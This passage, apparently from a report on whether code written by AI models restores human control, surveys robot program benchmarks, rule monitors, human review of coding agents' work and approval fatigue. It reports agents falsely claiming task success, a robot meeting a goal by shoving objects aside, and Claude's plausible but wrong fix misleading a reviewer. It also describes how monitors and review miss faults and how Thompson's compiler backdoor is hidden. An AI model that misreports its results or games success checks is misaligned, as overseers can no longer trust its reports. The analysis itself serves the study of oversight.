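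The vision-language-action models had trained on demonstrations of LIBERO, the benchmark that LIBERO-PRO alters, but had not practised the altered tasks. The fairest comparison is therefore with the code systems that had not practised them either, the best of which leads by six points. CaAP's 73.1% also counts runs that reached the goal and then undid it. By the same measure, it scored 53.9% without practice. ASPIRE's near-perfect score shows how well a strong model can debug a robot program when it can run the program repeatedly, inspect a record of every function call, and reset the scene each time, all of which is easy in a simulator. The tasks also require little of the delicate contact that vision-language-action models handle well.

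Code succeeds partly because of the functions that people supply. Fu and colleagues tested 12 models on seven tasks and gave them functions at different levels. A high-level function might pick up a named object, while a low-level one might only segment the image or work out joint angles. Success rose steadily with the level of the functions. Using only low-level functions, no model matched robotics researchers, whose debugged programs succeeded 88.5% of the time. Newer models have since closed this gap, and ASPIRE with Opus 5.5 reached 100% on the same family of tasks after practice. High-level functions make programs shorter and easier to read, but they also restrict what the robot can do and put more of its behaviour inside functions that the reader has to trust.

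Results on physical robots are fewer. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write programs for a two-armed robot, with and without advice that ASPIRE had recorded while solving similar tasks in simulation. With the advice, the robot put a bowl on a plate in 20 of 20 trials, lifted a soda can in 19 and handled a drawer in 11. Without it, the counts were 20, 13 and 0. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra directed the robot to solve a Rubik's Cube. A person gave the initial guidance and scrambled the cube. The first attempt failed after 51 minutes, and the next two succeeded in 39 and 77 minutes.

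### What a reader can and cannot find in the program

Whether someone can catch a fault before the robot moves depends on where the fault lies:

| Fault | Reading the program | Simulation | The robot itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The block goes left when the command said right | Shows it | Shows it | Shows it |
| The speed is too high for this arm | Shows it to someone who knows the arm's limits | Shows it if the simulator includes those limits | Shows it, perhaps by causing damage |
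| The robot has to stand too close to a table | Rarely shows it, because the program computes the position as it runs | Shows it for the layouts tested | Shows it |
| The detector picks the wrong object | Does not show it | Shows it only if simulated images resemble real ones | Shows it in the conditions tested |
| The object slips | Does not show it | Shows it if the simulator models friction well | Shows it |
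| The camera has moved since engineers calibrated it | Does not show it | Does not show it | Shows it |

A robot's perception functions, like the `find` modules, may not find what their names suggest. Liang and colleagues attributed many real-world failures to inaccurate detections, and noticed that MDETR found blocks more reliably when the program called them "square". Errors in checking whether an action succeeded can be as harmful as errors in locating objects. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a robot had lifted an object, but its vision function reported the object missing. A program that acted on this report might open the gripper to try again and drop the object.

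Constants can look harmless and still be wrong for a particular machine. Codex wrote a controller that keeps a pole upright on a moving cart with this rule:

control = *k*ₚ × error + *k*_d × rate of change of the error

The constants, called gains, determine how strongly the controller reacts. Codex set both to 1. Those values worked for the pole and for a simulated arm, although the arm's controller ignored gravity. On another arm, they could make the movement sluggish or cause growing oscillations. Liang and colleagues note that harder tasks may require adjusting the gains after watching the result, which their method could not do.

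Contact causes failures even when every movement goes as planned. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, gave nine combinations of model and harness 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with colour images but no separate object detector. The best, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 73.3% of attempts. The researchers sorted all 491 failures by the earliest stage at which something went wrong:

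| Stage | Failures |
|---|---|
| The robot did not demonstrably reach the right place | 280 |
| It got there but did not demonstrably gain control of the object | 77 |
| It did not complete the step, or completed it and lost the result | 122 |
| Only the gripper's final position was wrong | 6 |
| Unclear | 6 |

For the three strongest systems, more than half of the failures came after the robot had reached the right place. In some failed attempts, the software correctly reported a movement as complete because the gripper had reached its target, but the gripper was not holding the object. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 in one of its two harnesses.

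A program can include checks for such problems. CaAP lets the model insert a command that stops the program and returns control to the model when a condition fails, for instance when the program cannot confirm a grasp. The model then writes new code for the current scene. It can also choose which movements to record, and a vision model describes the recordings before the language model writes the next program. In a test on 30 tasks, stopping alone raised the success rate from 29.3% to 47.7%, recording alone raised it to 49.7%, and the two together raised it to 55.0%. Stopping does not undo what the robot has already done, and the model has to predict where checks will be needed.

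A robot can also reach the goal in a way its owner would not want. In one of ASPIRE's tasks, the robot has to move a plate to the stove, but a bowl and a box are in the way. Opus 5.5's program shoved both aside and then pushed the plate, while GPT-6 Astra's lifted the plate over them. Either method passes the success test. A person who read the first program might object to the shoving, but only if they recognized it in a list of coordinates.

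Simulation is a fairly good guide for simple tasks. Fu and colleagues trained a small model in a simulator to write robot programs, which lifted a cube in 80% of simulated trials and stacked cubes in 44%. On a physical arm, with 25 trials per task, the success rates were 84% and 76%. The simulator therefore predicted lifting well but underestimated stacking. Both tasks used rigid blocks on a table, so the results provide little evidence about cloth, liquids or crowded kitchens.

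### Limits, filters and temporal logic

Designed components can block some dangerous movements whatever the program asks for. The simplest is a limit between the program and the motors:

speed sent = min(speed requested, maximum speed)

Force limits work the same way, with a sensor that stops the arm if it presses too hard. These limits can make a collision less harmful, but a robot that stays within them can still put a knife in the wrong place.

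Motion planners check whether a path exists that avoids known obstacles. In CodeActionBench, the software rejects a movement when planning fails and stops one that stalls. In ASPIRE, a robot repeatedly failed to approach a radio because its program chose positions within about 20 centimetres of a table, inside the planner's safety margin. The planner rejected each attempt, and the log of rejections led the model to approach from another side. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes filters that calculate every state a robot could reach after an action and reject the action if any state is unsafe.

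Other rules concern the order of events, and a limit on a single movement cannot express them. *Linear temporal logic* adds words about time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "eventually", and *p* W *r* means that *p* must hold until *r* does, if *r* ever does. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, had GPT-4 translate household rules such as these:

| Rule | Formula |
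|---|---|
| Never pick up the phone | G ¬held(phone) |
| Turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book | ¬held(book) W on(coffee machine) |
| After putting the book on the shelf, go to the television | G (on(book, shelf) → F at(television)) |

Software compiles the formulas into an *automaton*, a fixed diagram of states that records what has happened so far and which events may come next. Before each action, a monitor checks where the action would lead. For the rule about the coffee machine, it works like this:

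| Proposed action | Has the machine been on? | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the book | No | Allow |
| Pick up the book | No | Block, and have a model explain why |
| Turn on the coffee machine | Yes, after this action | Allow |
| Pick up the book | Yes | Allow |

Yang and colleagues tested the monitor on Spot, a four-legged robot, with two tasks and up to ten rules for each:

| System | Obeyed the rules | Completed the task |
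|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 55% | 53% |
| Model that chooses actions, with the rules in its prompt | 34% | 98% |
| Model that chooses actions, with the monitor | 100% | 98% |

The model that had the rules only in its prompt never followed all of them when there were more than five. When a rule contradicted the task itself, the monitored robot stopped, while the other two systems tried to finish the task and broke the rule. The comparison puts Code as Policies at a disadvantage because it received no feedback during a run. The monitor checks actions and doesn't need readable code, so engineers could also attach one to a vision-language-action model if they can predict a movement's effects before the robot makes it.

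The perfect score also depended on experts checking every formula. In a simulated household, the monitored system obeyed the rules 100% of the time with checked formulas. With unchecked formulas, it obeyed them in 84% of runs in one set of tasks and 94% in another, and it completed fewer tasks because it was enforcing some wrong rules. Checking takes skill, since the formula for a rule as short as "you can visit hallway at most three times" mentions the hallway 13 times.

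Newer work extends such rules to measured quantities. *STeP* (2026) uses *signal temporal logic*, which can require, for example, that a gripper always stay at least 30 centimetres from a stove. *STeP* divides a task into stages and keeps the safety rules in force across them. *MANIGUARD* (2026) monitors robots in a simulator step by step and scores safety separately from task completion.

A monitor needs the truth value of each statement in its rules. MANIGUARD gets these values from the simulator, and Yang and colleagues gave their systems the object states and assumed that nothing mechanical would fail. In an ordinary home, cameras and learned detectors would have to provide this information. If a detector misclassifies the phone as a remote control, the monitor will let the robot pick it up.

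## Whether people inspect what the model writes

The restoration claim rests partly on people being able to read what a model writes, which helps only if somebody does read it. Most of the evidence on whether people do comes from software development, where models now write much of the code and colleagues have traditionally reviewed each change before it goes into use.

Take the company whose software holds every invoice above $10,000 for a person to check. Suppose that a model rewrites the rule like this:

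```
def needs_review(amount):
    return amount > 100000
```

The number has an extra zero. Whether anyone catches it depends on four things that are easy to confuse:

| What may be true | In this example | How a researcher could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The code is readable | It is two short lines of Python | Look at the code |
| Someone reads it | A colleague opens the change before approving it | Record what the colleague looks at |
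| The reader understands it | The colleague can explain that it picks out amounts above 100,000 | Ask what the code does |
| The reader finds the fault | The colleague knows the limit is $10,000 and notices the zero | Plant faults and count how many people catch |

Evidence for one row does not establish the next. For example, a developer could read this change, understand it fully and still approve it, because the company's real limit is not in the code.

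### What developers report

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, which are models that edit files, run commands and test code in a loop. They recruited 124 through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They received 583 submissions and discarded 251 of them because the person had finished in under 13 minutes. Nearly two-thirds of the 203 lived in the United States, and all of them currently used agents, so the percentages do not describe developers in general. The percentages also depend on people's memory of their own habits.

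When reviewing an agent's code, 63% compared the output with the requirements, 56% inspected the *diff* (a list of the lines that a change adds and removes), and 38% relied on automated tests. About half carefully reviewed most or all of the code, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with it. Half also agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

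A larger survey found a similar gap between attitudes and habits. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* reports that 96% of more than 1,100 developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always check it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells code-checking tools, and its announcement recommends automated review. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reported that nearly half of developers don't check such code, but developers who don't always check may still check most of the time.

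Experienced developers may be more careful. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), researchers watched 13 of them work with agents, and nine carefully reviewed every change. The same paper cites a study of open-source developers in which 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code.

### What public records show

On GitHub, a website where developers share code, a change usually arrives as a *pull request*. The project's maintainers can comment on it, then merge it into the project or reject it. Several studies use AIDev, a collection of pull requests by five coding agents, mostly from the first seven months of 2025.

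Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no review of any kind for 61.4% of the agents' pull requests. That looks alarming until one compares agents with people in the same projects:

| Who reviewed the pull request | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

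People were about as likely to comment on an agent's change as on a colleague's. But about 26% of their comments on agents' changes told an agent to do something, such as fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on people's changes. The rest included remarks as brief as "thanks".

The developer who started an agent may have checked its code before submitting it, even if the pull request shows no review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that this developer was the only person who had examined 40.1% of agents' pull requests, whereas 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' code therefore gets less independent review than people's if this developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as a reviewer.

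Studies also disagree about the trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. They approved 30.1% in their earlier reviews and 36.8% in their later ones. They also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. But the agents were updated that year, and the study did not measure code quality. If the code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments would be reasonable.

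Agarwal and colleagues, using different data, found that review had become more common. The share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as the share for pull requests written by people. Both findings could be right if more changes now get a review but regular reviewers put less effort into each one.

Maintainers can be quick to merge even important changes. *AI builds, We Analyze* (Ghammam and Almukhtar, 2026) examined 387 pull requests in which agents had changed build files, which control how source code becomes a finished program. Maintainers merged 238 of them, mostly without edits and right after automated checks passed. One maintainer wrote, "You are awesome! You can take my job now". A code checker found new problems in 66 of the 945 files the agents had changed, including a few passwords written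 directly into the files.

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, provide some evidence about faults. Kraishan (2026) counted them in *Not All Agents Are Equal*. Within 90 days, maintainers had reverted 11.5% of the merged changes written by people, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by an agent called Devin. The rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate. Kraishan found review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and 51.2% of GitHub Copilot's, yet maintainers reverted Copilot's changes twice as often. Developers may give the two agents different tasks, so this does not show that review is useless. A revert also requires someone to notice the fault. The faulty invoice rule would cause no crash, so it could easily go unnoticed for more than 90 days.

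A count of how often people take part in the work would be even harder to interpret. Suppose a company's agents write most of its code, and people steer or contribute to nine in ten of the changes. A developer who tells an agent to try another approach has steered it, perhaps without reading a line. Somebody may also have read the remaining changes carefully and found nothing to correct. A reader could therefore infer almost nothing from the figure about how much of the code people read or how many faults they missed.

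### Approving an agent's actions

Reviewing code covers only part of what a coding agent does. While it works, an agent may delete files or read a list of passwords, and these actions may leave no trace in the finished code. Many agents therefore stop to ask for permission.

Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or connecting to outside services. Of the developers who carefully read most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of these types with little scrutiny, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Careful reading of code evidently does not carry over to permission requests. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions with little scrutiny than those who did not (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues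 adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents. These habits are not necessarily mistakes, since approving familiar, harmless actions at a glance can be sensible.

Usage records also support this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Most requests are probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The rejected plans show that users object when they have something substantial to judge.

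A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begin with approval requests switched off. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The figure is over 40% for people who have used the agent for 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

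### Whether people catch what is wrong

Anthropic also ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier (a learned component that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

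Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. Even so, the test measured detection directly, which approval records cannot do. But it tested whether people noticed dangerous commands, and faults in long programs are usually harder to recognize.

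Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files with planted faults. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for only some participants. The label made people look longer, by up to 60% for one complex passage. Many participants said they had also read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not support this. Closer reading normally shortens the jumps between points of focus, and these were about as long as in unlabelled code.

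The experiment shows how people read code, but Khojah and colleagues did not score whether the participants found the faults. The label included the request that had supposedly produced the code, and seven participants used it as a requirement to check the code against. This suggests that including the request can help reviewers, because a reader who has only the code cannot judge how faithfully it translates the request.

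Overconfidence can make these problems worse. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarizes a 2023 experiment in which Perry and colleagues gave 47 people five security-related programming tasks. Some had an assistant that used an early Codex model. They wrote significantly less secure code than those without it and were more likely to believe their code was secure. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), 36% of those with the assistant wrote code that was open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. People who trusted the assistant less tended to write safer code.

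Other experiments gave less alarming results. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which an assistant raised the rate of critical security bugs by less than 10%, and another in which an assistant improved security on complex tasks. In the paper's own study, 44 professional developers each completed one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and one without. Copilot helped them write working code but did not significantly improve its security. All of them knew the researchers would assess security, but only two mentioned it in their requests to Copilot, and many did not realize their finished code was insecure.

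Agents' code may now be at least as secure as people's. In Kraishan's data, 2.9% of agents' pull requests contained a pattern associated with security flaws, compared with 4.6% of people's. But even if agents' code is safer on average, people may not have become better at recognizing the unsafe parts.

### Why careful reading is hard to sustain

Volume is the most obvious reason. In Kraishan's data, the median pull request by a person changed 52 lines and the median one by Claude Code changed 495, which would take almost ten times as long to read at the same speed. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and Lazzari, 2026) cites records from development teams in which code-review time rose by 441%.

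Each line can also take more effort, because the reader did not write it. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 articles and online discussions about code review and found many complaints that the intent behind code was lost. A reviewer can ask a colleague why they chose a strange method, and will often assume that there was a reason. With a model's code, the reviewer has to reconstruct a reason that may never have existed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written.

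Faults are harder to notice when a model's output looks polished. Models write tidy code with sensible names, and the faulty invoice rule has a clear name, correct grammar and a plausible number. Some of the developers whom Agarwal and colleagues quote describe approving tidy code because it looks professional. Their accounts come from articles and forums, so they reflect what developers believe is happening but don't measure how often it happens.

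People can then accept code too early because it passes its tests. If the tests for the invoice rule try only $900 and $200,000, the faulty version passes because neither amount falls between the two limits. Testing can also miss faults in less obvious ways. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found that published code for checking one set of benchmark programs had never run the benchmark's tests. New test cases later exposed faults in 79 programs that had passed an audit for correctness.

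People also get used to approving requests. They tend to watch a system less closely when it usually works, especially when they are busy with something else, a tendency called *automation complacency*. Users learn from each harmless request that approving is safe, which would explain why Anthropic's testers did worse as requests accumulated. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge also described how operators get less practice at handling failures when a system fails less often. As agents improve, they could therefore make fewer mistakes while people become worse at finding them.

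### Coding without reading the code

Some people do not read the code at all, even though it is readable. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this *vibe coding*. Michels and colleagues define it as describing what one wants in ordinary language and checking the result by running the program instead of reading the code.

Running a program shows only what it does in the cases someone tries. People who judged database queries by their results had the same problem, because a wrong query could return a plausible table. Automated tests would cover more cases, but *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 firsthand accounts and similar sources, reports that many vibe coders skip testing or leave quality checks to the AI.

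*Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) examined 335 GitHub projects whose developers described them as vibe-coded. Only 52.8% contained any tests, compared with about 90% of popular projects. The share of vibe-coded projects with tests rose from 42.9% in 2025 to 72.2% in late 2026. Many vibe-coded projects are probably small or experimental, so tests matter less for them, and a project that has tests may still leave much of its code untested. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources and rated the evidence on the short-term quality and defects of vibe-coded software as weak.

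### Tests, staged release and review by other models

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that teams should stop requiring a person to review every change. According to research that Monperrus cites, human review was never very good at finding deep errors, and it takes 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organizations. When agents write the code, people tend to approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, so mandatory review slows work and gives false assurance. Monperrus proposes that tests, security scans and an independent reviewing agent check each change, and that people step in when the agent is unsure, the change is risky or someone must take legal responsibility.

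Teams can also limit the damage from faults that nobody has found. In a *staged release*, a new version goes to a small share of users first, and the team withdraws it if something goes wrong. These methods differ in what they could reveal about the invoice rule:

| Check | Could it reveal the extra zero? |
|---|---|
| Tests at $900 and $200,000 | No, since the right and wrong rules give the same results |
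| A test at $30,000 | Yes, if whoever writes the test knows the limit |
| Staged release | Only if someone notices that invoices have stopped arriving for review |
| A second model that has only the code | Probably not, since 100,000 is a reasonable limit |
| A second model that also has the company's policy | Yes, though it may still miss it |

Even a machine-checked proof would not reveal an extra zero in the rule if the specification contained the same error. A person or a model has to compare the rule with what the company wants.

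Models that review code are still unreliable at finding defects. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of 584 pull requests with known defects, the best systems caught about a third. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the defects even though 78.0% of its comments were useful, so a team that judged it by its comments would overestimate it. These results are weaker evidence for keeping human reviewers than they seem, because the benchmark did not measure how many defects people would have caught, and two of the three systems tested could neither run the code nor use tools.

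A reviewing model can also reject correct code. Farrag had six models review short programs and found that asking them for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict raised the rate of wrongful rejections by 5.4 percentage points. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. Some of their edits to wrongly rejected programs broke working code.

Monperrus concedes that a model may miss the kinds of flaw it tends to write, and suggests using several different models and requiring them to agree. In practice, reviews by agents have not always been independent. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. In 928 of them an agent reviewed an agent's code, and in 94% of those it was reviewing its own code. Different models can also miss the same flaw if they all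 receive the same incomplete request.

Zhong and colleagues also found that developers adopted 16.6% of the changes that AI reviewers proposed and 56.5% of those that people proposed. Some of the ignored changes may have been good, but the difference suggests that developers still find other people's advice more useful. People's comments covered more topics, including why the code was written as it was, while over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments were about defects or improvements to the code.

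Ending routine review could also weaken the human checks that Monperrus wants to keep. Agarwal and colleagues describe a cycle in which people who read less code understand less of the system, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change. They call the missing understanding "comprehension debt". They have not yet tested this account, but if it is right, the people an agent consults about a risky change will have had little recent practice judging such changes.

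## The arguments over restored control and relocated opacity

The restoration claim and the relocation claim each rest on three premises:

| | Restoration | Relocation |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | The model affects the world only through the artifact | The model settles what matters while it writes the artifact |
| Second premise | The artifact is in a language with a fixed meaning | The writing step is learned, and nobody can read it |
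| Third premise | People and software can check, limit and edit the artifact before it runs | Checks cover only what somebody thought to specify |
| Conclusion | People can control the behaviour without understanding the model | The unreadable step still determines whatever the checks leave open |

The faulty invoice rule, `amount > 100000` where the company's limit was $10,000, supports both arguments. The model can affect the company's payments only through this line, the line has only one meaning in Python, and anyone can delete the extra zero. But the model produced the number, its weights do not show why, and a test exposes the mistake only if someone thinks to try an amount between $10,000 and $100,000. Since both arguments can be true of the same code, much of the dispute is about which matters more in practice.

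### Who defends what

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counts code interpreters as *neurosymbolic* AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic software that follows explicit rules. On this view, whenever a model runs code, symbolic software does a significant share of the task. Marcus's main example is the coding agent Claude Code, whose leaked source includes a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep.

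Marcus mainly argues that explicit rules make AI more reliable, which is a narrower claim than saying they restore control. Few people could predict what 486 nested branches will do, and Marcus calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess." *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* adds that the agent "still can't be trusted."

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a stricter arrangement called LLM-Modulo, in which a model suggests a plan and a set of critics tests it. One critic might check that each action is possible when its turn comes, and another that the plan stays within budget. The system sends their objections back to the model, which tries again. A plan goes ahead only when every critic responsible for correctness accepts it, so the guarantee of correctness does not depend on how the model found it.

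On block-stacking problems, GPT-4 alone produced a correct plan about a third of the time. When a plan validator checked its plans and gave it up to 15 rounds of feedback, the success rate rose to 82%. Newer models working alone plan far better than GPT-4 did, but only the validator can guarantee that a plan is correct.

Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of this loop because checking every attempt would take too long. Instead, an expert approves a description of the possible actions once for each subject area, and users fill in missing details once for each problem. However, a model helps write the description that the critics use. If the description omits a condition and the expert doesn't notice, the critics will accept every plan that violates that condition.

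Ought, a research organization, makes a related argument about how developers should train AI systems. In its terms, a *process-based* system works through a task in steps that people can understand, and people supervise each one. Developers train an *outcome-based* system as a whole and supervise only its final results. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work, without needing to have seen similar telescopes succeed, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

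Ought prefers process-based systems partly because it expects capable models to game any measure of outcomes. It concedes that developers can almost always improve a score by training all the parts together, and that this "messes with the meaning of the components". Something similar happened with the visual modules named `find`, which did not find things. A readable program also does not show that anyone supervised the process that produced it. For example, developers who reward a coding model for programs that pass tests are supervising outcomes.

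### What else the model influences

A model may do more than write the finished program. A coding agent also runs commands while it works, and many systems let the model describe the result to the user. Defenders of the restoration claim can reply that engineers can log and restrict each command like any other artifact, and replace the model's description with fixed sentences. Both measures make the system less flexible.

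A model can also influence the people who check its code. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the software security company Trail of Bits, describes a crash in Vendetect, a tool that searches for copied code. When a user asked Claude for help, Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself, which can use up the memory available for such calls, and submitted a rewritten version with a detailed explanation.

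The developer who reviewed the change had written the original function months earlier and found the explanation plausible. The new version no longer crashed, but it no longer produced output either, and it failed the project's tests. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalization, which macOS does not distinguish by default. The code was readable and the reviewer knew the tool well, but only running the program exposed the fault.

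### How fixed the meaning is

Formal languages are more precise than ordinary ones. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, write that formal languages avoid errors caused by ambiguity. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* argues that people can debug C and Python programs because they can read the code and understand exactly what it does.

This precision has gaps. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a C function that adds 1 to a whole number into Python. All three wrote `return n + 1`, which looks the same as the original. On most computers, the largest number the C function can receive is 2,147,483,647. Given that number, Python returns 2,147,483,648, but the C standard leaves the result undefined, so the C program might crash or return a negative number. An exact translation would require knowing what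 the original developer expected in that case. The standard does identify the case as undefined, so a careful reader can find the gap.

Requests in ordinary language have no such standard. In a blog post, Keles imagines a model that always writes a plausible program for the request. A user who asks it for a note-taking app gets one of a huge number of reasonable apps. The model decides how to store the notes, how to handle errors and how secure the app should be, and the user may discover these decisions only later. Each decision has a precise meaning once it is in code, but it may not be the one the user wanted. Keles worries that people will become consumers of software they meant to produce.

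One reply is that human programmers also fill gaps in requests, and nobody can inspect their brains. Companies control programmers' work by reviewing it, testing it and limiting access, and they could do the same with a model's work. But a programmer can usually remember and explain an odd decision, and is accountable for it. A model can also give an explanation, but it may not reflect how the model made the decision.

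### How much the checks leave open

Fu and colleagues, who favour code as the link between models and their tools, warn that "the green test is not the full specification." They propose attaching to each check a statement of what it can and cannot verify, and to each accepted action a record of the checks run, the parts left untested and the remaining risks. For the invoice rule, a good record would show that nobody had tried amounts between $10,000 and $100,000, but somebody would still have to realize that this range mattered.

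A list of permitted actions blocks all others, so its writers do not have to predict each danger, as they would with a list of forbidden actions. If the executor can pay only registered vendors, the relocation argument applies only to the choices that remain, such as how much to pay one of them.

A complete specification would leave no important choices open. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, it did not matter how Alpöge and Claude had found it, because Lean had checked every step. The opacity of the writing step matters more as a specification leaves more out. The two sides disagree about how much of what people want from ordinary software they can realistically write down.

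### The comparison with compilers

Few programmers read the machine code their compilers produce, and some people conclude that programmers need not read a model's code either. Haldar draws this comparison in *LLMs are compilers* and defends it in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, which describes programming in ordinary language as another large step up in abstraction.

A common objection to comparing language models with compilers is that a compiler gives the same output every time and a model does not. Haldar replies that engineers have always combined unreliable parts. Vando, in *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, rejects both the comparison and this objection to it. A compiler could choose at random where in the processor to keep each value, and its programs would still work. Engineers can remove the randomness from a language model, but it would still make mistakes.

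For Vando, the difference is that programming languages have defined meanings and prompts do not. Let *B*(*s*) be the set of behaviours that a language's definition allows for the source code *s*. A correct compiler K must satisfy

behaviour of K(*s*) ∈ *B*(*s*)

for every valid *s*. A compiler that makes random choices can meet this requirement as long as each choice keeps the program within *B*(*s*). Java's definition runs to 892 pages, and a program that behaves differently from what it promises reveals a bug that somebody can fix. For a request *q* in ordinary language, nobody has defined *B*(*q*), so there is nothing equivalent to check the model's program against.

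Compilers also have bugs. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, notes that the testing tool Csmith found many in C compilers, though none in the formally verified optimizer of the CompCert compiler. But developers can repair a compiler like any other designed component, and Eline adds that they can then write a test that catches the bug if it returns.

When a model writes a compiler, people can check its work against a specification. Jones tested one such compiler in *An LLM generated C compiler*. It handled correct C programs well but was very poor at detecting certain kinds of incorrect ones. At least one of its optimizations appeared to do nothing, although the compiler's source contained code meant to perform it. Someone who only read that code could have believed the optimization worked.

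A published definition does not protect people from a compiler that somebody has deliberately altered. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture by one of the creators of the operating system Unix, describes how to hide such a change:

1. Alter the C compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that works for any account.
2. Alter it again so that, whenever it compiles its own source code, it adds both alterations to the new compiler.
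3. Compile and install this version, then delete both alterations from the source code.

The source code now looks clean, but the installed compiler puts the alterations back whenever somebody uses it to build a new version of the compiler. Thompson concluded that no amount of "source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code.

Both sides can draw on Thompson's lecture. People have long relied on compilers and computer chips that they never inspected. But the lecture shows that reading a program cannot reveal a fault in the tools that run it, so the claim that readable programs restore control holds only if those tools are trustworthy. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than inspecting it. This suggestion applies less directly to a language model, because people choose its training data and methods but nobody writes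 its weights.

A note in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture refers to a later countermeasure, which uses a second, unrelated compiler. An investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, the final output should be identical to it. This works only if the compiler is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same source. Two language models can write different but equally acceptable programs for one request, so a mismatch would not show that either program is wrong.

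### One program, many programs and a very large program

Suppose that a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of the programs it writes, and that a company needs 10,000 results a day. The company could use one program for all of them or have the model write a new program each time:

| | One program | A new program for each result |
|---|---|---|
| What a 1% error rate means | A 1% chance that every result is wrong | About 100 wrong results a day |
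| Average number of wrong results a day | 100 | 100 |
| Reviews needed to cover everything | One, plus one for each later change | 10,000 a day |

The restoration claim is most plausible for a program that a model writes once and a company reviews and runs for years. The model has no further influence, and a single careful review protects every later run. If the invoice rule is wrong, an employee can correct it, and it stays corrected.

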